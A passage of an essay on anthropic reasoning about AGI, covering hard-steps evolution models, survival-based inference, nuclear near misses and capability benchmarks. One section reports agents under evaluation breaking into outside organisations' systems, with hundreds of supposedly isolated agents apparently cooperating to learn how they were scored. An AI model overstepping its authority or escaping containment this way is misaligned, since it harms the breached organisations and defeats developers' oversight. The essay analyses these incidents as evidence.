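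- **Competition.** The first organisms to make a breakthrough may occupy the available space and prevent others from repeating it.
- **Changed conditions.** Success may destroy the circumstances that made a step possible. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis later filled the air with it.

They apply similar reasoning to human intelligence. Other species also use tools, solve problems and pass on learned behaviour. Human-like intelligence may even have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and our own species may have driven the others extinct, although researchers still debate whether humans caused the Neanderthals to disappear.

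Mills and colleagues explain the timing mainly by the level of oxygen in the atmosphere. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reached this reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history so far. Carter had found it hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, and the late rise of oxygen is one. Mills and colleagues claim to have produced a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but not to have refuted it.

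In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any particular step might have waited for the right conditions. But he argues that the hard-steps model predicts two facts that would otherwise look like coincidences. The major steps are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time the Earth has left. He also asks why the universe seems empty if planets like ours regularly produce civilisations. To explain that, Mills and colleagues would need some other enormous obstacle, perhaps still ahead of us.

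The even spacing is weaker evidence than it appears, because Hanson and others proposed it as a test for identifying hard steps, and a list chosen partly for its spacing will be evenly spaced. The match between the spacing and the remaining time is harder to dismiss, though it comes from a single planet.

Andrew Watson takes a position between the two. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), he keeps the hard steps but adds periods after them in which the next step cannot happen. More than a billion years passed, for instance, between the first complex cells and the changes in climate and chemistry to which they eventually led. If Δ is the total length of these delays, the last of n steps happens on average at

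(n × t₀ + Δ) / (n + 1)

A model with four hard steps best fits the date when humans appeared if there were no delays. If delays totalled 1.5 billion years, the best fit is between two and three steps. Watson's candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. He includes the last because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

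Astronomers may eventually be able to choose between these models. If there are no hard steps, old Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen in their atmospheres, whereas Watson expects oxygen from photosynthesis to be extremely rare. A detection would need checking, because some chemical processes release oxygen without life, but oxygen together with methane would be a strong sign of life. For now the dispute continues. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says the criticism has reduced the impact of Hanson's related model of expanding alien civilisations, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes both the older proposals and the alternative without hard steps.

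If Mills and colleagues are right, the argument from evolution to AGI becomes stronger, because intelligence would have been likely to evolve once environmental conditions allowed it, and AI researchers do not have to wait for conditions such as sufficient oxygen. If Watson is right, one of the few hard steps lies between animals and humans, where a hard step would weaken that argument most.

Long delays also tighten the limit on recent hard steps. If the steps towards human intelligence could begin only when oxygen approached its present level, we would have used 0.4 of the 1.5 billion years available. With one hard step in that period, 27% of successful planets would finish as early as ours. With two the figure is 7%, and with three it is 2%. So even on this assumption, a single hard step between animals and humans would be quite compatible with the date of our arrival.

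### How far to raise estimates of computing power

Some forecasters treat the computation that evolution performed as an upper limit on what AGI will require. Most of these estimates ignore selection effects. If our ancestors were lucky, a single rerun of evolution would usually fail to produce human-level intelligence, and forecasters would have to multiply the limit by the number of attempts needed.

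Hard steps before the first nervous systems don't affect the estimate, because engineers don't need to evolve cells. Only luck in the evolution of brains counts, and brains evolved over roughly the past 600 million years. If that period contained one hard step with an expected waiting time of 10 billion years, the step would happen in about 6% of reruns, and engineers would need about 17 attempts on average. They would need about 170 if the waiting time were 100 billion years, and about 56,000 if there were two steps in a row with waiting times of 100 billion years each.

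These corrections are modest compared with the other uncertainties. Two hard steps of 100 billion years each would add fewer than five orders of magnitude to the computing power required. Shulman and Bostrom's range for that computing power covers 13 orders of magnitude, and they could not say whether clever engineering would save 5 orders or 25.

But the timing evidence sets no upper limit on the correction. A step with a waiting time of 10^15 years would require about 1.7 million attempts, yet it would have taken no longer on Earth than a step with a waiting time of 10 billion years. We can estimate a maximum number of hard steps, but we have only convergent evolution and general judgement to tell us how hard each one was. Convergence offers some reassurance about the path from simple nervous systems to crows and octopuses. A forecaster using SSA has to choose a correction for the path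 from there to humans largely by guesswork.

SIA leads to a smaller correction, because it all but rules out worlds where intelligence is extremely rare.

### The verdict and the missing premise

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. For followers of SSA, that conclusion rests on this evidence, which gives perhaps moderate support. Intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but many of the ways it could have been hard are now unlikely.

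Their conclusion is strongest for the period since nervous systems appeared. Sophisticated abilities evolved several times from very simple beginnings, and the hard-steps model allows for few lucky accidents that recent. This supports the evolutionary argument if the difficult parts of designing an AI correspond to what evolution achieved in that period. The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks the difficulty lies in the neuron or in a lucky early brain design.

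Even if we knew that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, it would not follow that engineers can build AGI soon. Evolution could have had a smooth path to intelligence and still have needed hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals to follow it. The argument from problem difficulty also needs the premise that a problem that was not extremely hard for evolution would not be extremely hard for engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom do not try to defend that premise.

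Shulman divides the evidence about when AGI will arrive into two parts: how many hard problems must be solved first, and how good people are at solving them. Evolution gives some information about the problems. To judge how quickly people can solve them, he looks at past progress in machine learning, neuroscience and computer hardware.

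## What survivors can still learn about AGI

Observation selection effects hide only outcomes that leave no observers, such as a catastrophic AGI. Survivors can still look back on AIs that failed, AIs that did limited harm and every stage of progress in between. All of this could have gone differently and people would still have been there to notice, just as they could have existed on an Earth without bats.

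### If AGI is only sometimes fatal

On the no-evidence view, survivors can't learn from their survival, because they were certain to find no AGI catastrophe in their past. But if some AGIs are harmless, some survivors should be living alongside one, so they can still learn from the absence of any AGI.

To see how much, we can change the running example. Easy AGI now means a 5% chance each year that somebody builds an AGI of any kind, and the first one kills everyone with probability d. If it doesn't, we assume humanity is safe from later ones. Under Hard AGI, nobody builds one. After 50 years, you are alive and see no AGI.

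Under Easy AGI, there is a 7.7% chance that nobody builds an AGI in 50 years and a 92.3% chance that somebody does. In the second case, people survive with probability 1 − d. The no-evidence view holds survival fixed, so we divide the chance of seeing no AGI by the total chance of being alive:

Pr(no AGI | survival, Easy AGI) = 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.923 × (1 − d))

Suppose the first AGI is fatal nine times in ten. Under Easy AGI, 7.7% of histories contain no AGI and 9.2% contain one that people survive, so people survive in 16.9% of histories, and 45% of those contain no AGI. Under Hard AGI, 100% of the histories with survivors contain no AGI. Survivors who start from even odds and see no AGI should therefore lower their confidence in Easy AGI to 0.45 / (0.45 + 1), or about 31%.

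| Chance that the first AGI kills everyone | Surviving histories with no AGI, under Easy AGI | Easy AGI on the no-evidence view | Easy AGI on the ordinary-evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 7.1% |
| 99% | 89% | 47% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 45% | 31% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 14% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| 0% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

The last column is constant because, under Easy AGI, the chance of being alive and seeing no AGI is 7.7% however deadly AGI is. The two views agree if AGI is never lethal, and they disagree more the deadlier it is.

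These figures depend somewhat on the assumption that only the first AGI is dangerous. If every later AGI carried the same risk, as in the model from Ćirković and colleagues, fewer survivors would have an AGI in their past. The 31% would rise to 43%, and the 12.5% to 21%.

Many people who worry about AGI think it would probably, but not certainly, kill everyone, so they can't claim the full 50%. Someone who thinks the first AGI is as likely to spare humanity as to destroy it should update almost as far as someone who holds the ordinary-evidence view.

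### Why we see language models

Leake's dialogue presents the idea that we see language models because anything much more capable would have killed us. A LessWrong contributor developed a more cautious version. The contributor suspects that somebody could build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with much less computing power than the leading language models use. If so, humanity has been lucky that nobody has done it.

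One lucky event early on is more probable than a long series of separate ones, in which researchers keep overlooking a method they could have found. The early luck might be that the first breakthroughs led to language models, which had no goals about the outside world, rather than to agents that pursue goals and improve themselves. The contributor called this a passing intuition and was not confident in it.

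A commenter replied that selection can favour language models only to the extent that agents would have killed us by now. He thought that AI had destroyed almost no worlds yet, because the systems people were building would still need a major change before they could. He also pointed out that we can check the history of AI to see whether humanity had one lasting protection or several lucky escapes. Once we have checked, we have less left to infer from our survival.

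A made-up example shows why the first point matters. Suppose AI research leads first to harmless language models in 20% of branches, by weight, and to agents in the other 80%. If agents have killed everyone in 90% of their branches, 71% of survivors see language models. If agents have killed everyone in only 2% of their branches, that share is 20.3%, so selection explains almost none of why survivors see language models.

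The contributor's argument also depends on how we count observers. If there are many branches and the reference class contains only people alive now, seeing language models would favour the deadlier hypothesis by 3.5 to 1. On the ordinary calculation, seeing them favours neither hypothesis, because the chance of being alive and seeing language models is 20% under both. Davis and simon disagreed about the broken collider because they counted observers differently.

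The distinction between language models and agents has also become less useful, since developers now run language models as agents that carry out long tasks on computers. If any AI more capable than the early models would kill everyone, their successors should already have done so. A defender of this claim can say that the lethal level must be higher than it seemed, but the claim predicts very little if its defenders raise that level with every new model.

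### A disaster with several causes

People can often estimate the risk of an unsurvivable disaster by studying its causes separately. *Anthropic signature* gives the example of a civilisation that can end only if a large pandemic and a large recession happen together. Survivors can find large pandemics and large recessions in their history, but never both at once.

Suppose that large pandemics and recessions each happen in 10% of years, independently of each other, and that nobody survives a year with both. Selection removes no histories because of a pandemic alone, so survivors who look only at years without a recession should find large pandemics in about 10% of them. They can measure the frequency of recessions the same way, using years without a large pandemic. Multiplying the two frequencies gives 1% a year, which is the true risk of the combination, even though no survivor could have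 seen it.

This works only if the causes are independent. If pandemics tend to cause recessions, the real risk is higher, and no one survives in the histories that would show the link most clearly. But people survive mild pandemics and mild recessions, so they can check whether the two tend to coincide.

The discussion of *Anthropically Blind* includes a version with coins. In the simplest case, you die if two coins both land heads. Each coin is equally likely to be fair or to have tails on both sides. After several tosses, you have seen each coin land heads, but never both on the same toss. You now know that both coins are fair, so the next toss has a one in four chance of killing you, even though you survived all the earlier ones. The post's author replied that the reasoning would be the same if two heads revealed a diamond, so it doesn't depend on death being the outcome.

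In the harder case, you die only if a hidden third coin also lands heads, and you don't know whether that coin is fair or has two tails. If the two visible coins land heads and you are still alive, the hidden one must have landed tails. On the ordinary calculation, this near miss favours a two-tailed coin over a fair one by 2 to 1.

Even someone who holds survival fixed should learn from the near miss. If the hidden coin were fair, survivors would see two heads on one toss in seven, because selection would remove half the tosses on which both visible coins landed heads. If the hidden coin had tails on both sides, they would see two heads on one toss in four. Seeing two heads therefore favours the two-tailed coin by 1.75 to 1.

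This calculation requires knowing how often to expect near misses. We know that two fair coins both land heads a quarter of the time, but not how often AI should get out of control. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that for wars, diseases and asteroids, we have some idea of how the damage grows with the size of the event, so small ones are informative about large ones. With AI, the threshold at which a system becomes capable enough to kill everyone is like the hidden coin, because we don't know where it is.

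### Nuclear close calls

The cold war provides the best-known record of near misses. Lewis, Williams, Pelopidas and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, argue that declassified documents and interviews suggest the world has been lucky. The Effective Altruism Forum essay that likened surviving the nuclear age to living in a universe suited to life gives four examples:

- In 1961, an American bomber carrying two nuclear weapons crashed in North Carolina. A single switch prevented one of them from exploding.
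- In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, officers on a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Vasili Arkhipov refused.
- In 1980, a falling tool damaged a missile in Arkansas. The missile later exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.
- In 1995, a scientific rocket launched from Norway looked like a nuclear missile, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate.

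The essay treats each incident as a coin toss, which gives humanity a 6.25% chance of getting through all four. To allow for other dangers, it then assumes that a nuclear catastrophe before 2020 had a 95% chance of happening and would have reduced the population by 95%.

On these assumptions, if there are many worlds, those without a nuclear war contain about 51% of everyone alive in the 2020s. If nuclear war had been practically impossible, everyone would live in a world without one. The absence of a war therefore favours safety by about 2 to 1, even if we accept many worlds and count only people alive now.

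*Anthropic Arguments and MAD* draws the general lesson from the case of mutually assured destruction (MAD), the policy of deterring an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker in return. The more people would survive a nuclear war, the stronger the evidence that the absence of one gives for the policy having worked. In the essay's example, if half the population survived a war, our peaceful history would favour safety by about 10 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

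A commenter on the essay objected that we should count only people capable of thinking about selection effects. A war that halved the population might reduce the number of such people tenfold, because it would destroy cities with universities. The factor of 10 would then fall to about 3. As with AGI, the strength of the evidence depends on a disputed choice of reference class. The evidence disappears completely only if a war leaves no members of that class.

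*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* argues that explanation by observation selection would also apply to facts it clearly doesn't explain. King George VI had five siblings. A person who knows this could not exist, with exactly that knowledge, in a world where he had six, but nobody would explain the size of his family by selection. A commenter replied that a nuclear war greatly changes how many people are around to ask questions, while an extra royal sibling does not. This is a good reply, but the post's second criticism is harder to answer.

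Someone who asks why the cold war stayed cold usually wants to know whether peace was a coincidence or had causes that people could learn from. Selection doesn't answer that question. The post compares offering it as an answer to telling someone just soaked by a sprinkler that only wet people ask why they are wet. The post also cites the two world wars as a challenge to the idea that selection removes setbacks to civilisation.

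The record of close calls can help answer the question about causes, but only if we can judge how dangerous each one was. The podcaster Julia Galef told the philosopher Toby Ord in 2021 that she would have given many of the incidents a 25% chance of leading to war. With ten independent incidents, that leaves a 5.6% chance of peace. She took the absence of war as a reason to doubt her estimates. If each incident had only a 1% chance, the chance of peace would be 90%, so on the ordinary calculation peace favours the lower estimate by 16 to 1.

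In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong supports this kind of update. He asked seven people whether surviving the cold war was evidence that it had been less dangerous, and five gave what he considers the wrong answer. He had made the same mistake until a few months earlier. He thinks people are misled because only survivors can discuss the question.

### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) found that the attackers were probably AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined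 in, apparently to understand how the evaluation was scored.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures the same month. Three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations that were set up incorrectly, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

Selection by survival did not hide any of these incidents, because everyone survived them. On Thomas's view, survivors could take the frequency of such events at face value. Incomplete reporting is a more serious problem, because outsiders mostly learn of the cases that companies or their victims disclose.

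The incidents are direct evidence that current agents sometimes exceed their authority and that developers' attempts to contain them can fail. A catastrophe caused by an uncontrolled AGI would probably require both. The Hugging Face case also shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. None of this required an agent to have the aim of harming people, since the aim of understanding the scoring seems to have been enough.

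But the July 2026 incidents are weak evidence about extinction. An agent that can break into a company's computers is still far from able to kill everyone, and nobody has seen how capable it would need to be. If the agents involved had no chance of causing extinction, people were certain to survive, and their survival is no reassurance about more capable agents. If there was a real chance, the incidents were near misses in the same sense as the nuclear ones, and surviving them is some evidence of safety.

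The incidents also bear more on whether AGI would be dangerous than on whether it is hard to build. On the no-evidence view, this affects the first calculation. If the incidents lead someone to raise the chance that the first AGI is fatal from 50% to 90%, that person should also raise their confidence in Easy AGI from 12.5% to 31%. This is because the absence of AGI is weaker evidence of difficulty if most worlds that built one left no survivors.

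### Measuring how close AI has come

People can measure what AI systems can do, so they don't have to infer the difficulty of AGI from its absence. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its figures for recent models, reducing them by up to 20%.

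METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, says time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months.

Scores on two difficult tests have risen even faster. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the best AI scored about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve, the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test came out (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026).

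| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released in 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |
| Hardest level of FrontierMath | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The 62.7% comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026), which used the same supporting software for every model. Astra scored 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI.

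AGI, as defined here, must match or exceed humans in virtually all cognitive domains, so excellent results in mathematics and puzzles aren't enough to show that a system is AGI. Research is a broader test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The experiment used models older than Astra. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security (September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

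AI has continued to produce new mathematics since then. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with computer-checkable proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

### What is left of the inference from absence

Measurements like these weaken the inference from absence because they explain why there was no AGI in earlier decades. A model that could manage only tasks of a few minutes in 2023 was far from AGI, and its predecessors were even further away. Suppose that AGI is always fatal and that the methods researchers actually use could have produced one only in the last three years, with a 5% chance in each year. The ordinary calculation then gives Easy AGI a probability of 46%, compared with 50% on the no-evidence view.

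Direct evidence can easily outweigh a difference that small. Suppose you judge that the recent progress is ten times as likely if AGI is easy as if it is hard. Your confidence in Easy AGI would rise to about 90% on the ordinary calculation and 91% on the no-evidence view. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and people disagree about the real one. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Someone who agrees with him would use a factor closer to one because of their view of language models, not because of observation selection effects.

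The inference from absence is stronger against routes to AGI that the tests don't measure. Two examples are the LessWrong contributor's suspicion that a superintelligence needs little computing power and the old hope that something like Eurisko would improve itself without limit. If such a method had been within reach since the 1970s and was certain to be fatal, the two views would still differ as widely as in the original example.

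Selection could also affect what survivors measure. Miller and Turchin suggest that if you were certain to survive, you might expect to see diminishing returns from AI, or a safety method that works surprisingly well. If faster progress had killed people in other branches, then with many branches and the narrow class, survivors would live disproportionately in branches where progress was slow. This would make AGI look harder than it is, so it gives no reason to discount the rapid progress that people have measured.

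### If somebody builds an AGI and people survive

If someone built an AGI that did not kill everyone, people could no longer argue that AGI must be hard to build because nobody has built one. It would still be true that no AGI had wiped out humanity, but this would bear on how dangerous AGI is, since everyone would know that building one was possible.

How much surviving the first AGI should reassure us depends on whether we treat our survival as evidence. Suppose Easy AGI is true, and you think the first AGI is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of killing everyone. Somebody builds one within 50 years, and you live. If you update on your survival in the ordinary way, your confidence in the deadlier hypothesis should fall from 50% to 10%.

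On the no-evidence view, living alongside an AGI should lower the probability that the first AGI is usually fatal only to 37%. Among surviving histories, 55% contain an AGI if the first one is usually fatal, compared with 92% if it is usually harmless. So someone who doesn't count survival as evidence should still learn something from living alongside an AGI.

Both figures assume that the danger from the first AGI has passed. But an AGI might be harmless while its developers restrict what it can do and become lethal once they give it more freedom. One company might also build a safe AGI while another builds one with different goals. A few months without a catastrophe after the first AGI would be weak evidence against either danger.

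What we can infer now therefore depends on whether Astra is an AGI, which is disputed. If it is, AGI is not too hard to build, and the remaining question is whether Astra or its successors will be catastrophic. If it is not, nobody has yet observed how people fare with an AGI, and the best evidence about how hard one is to build is what Astra and other current systems still fail to do.
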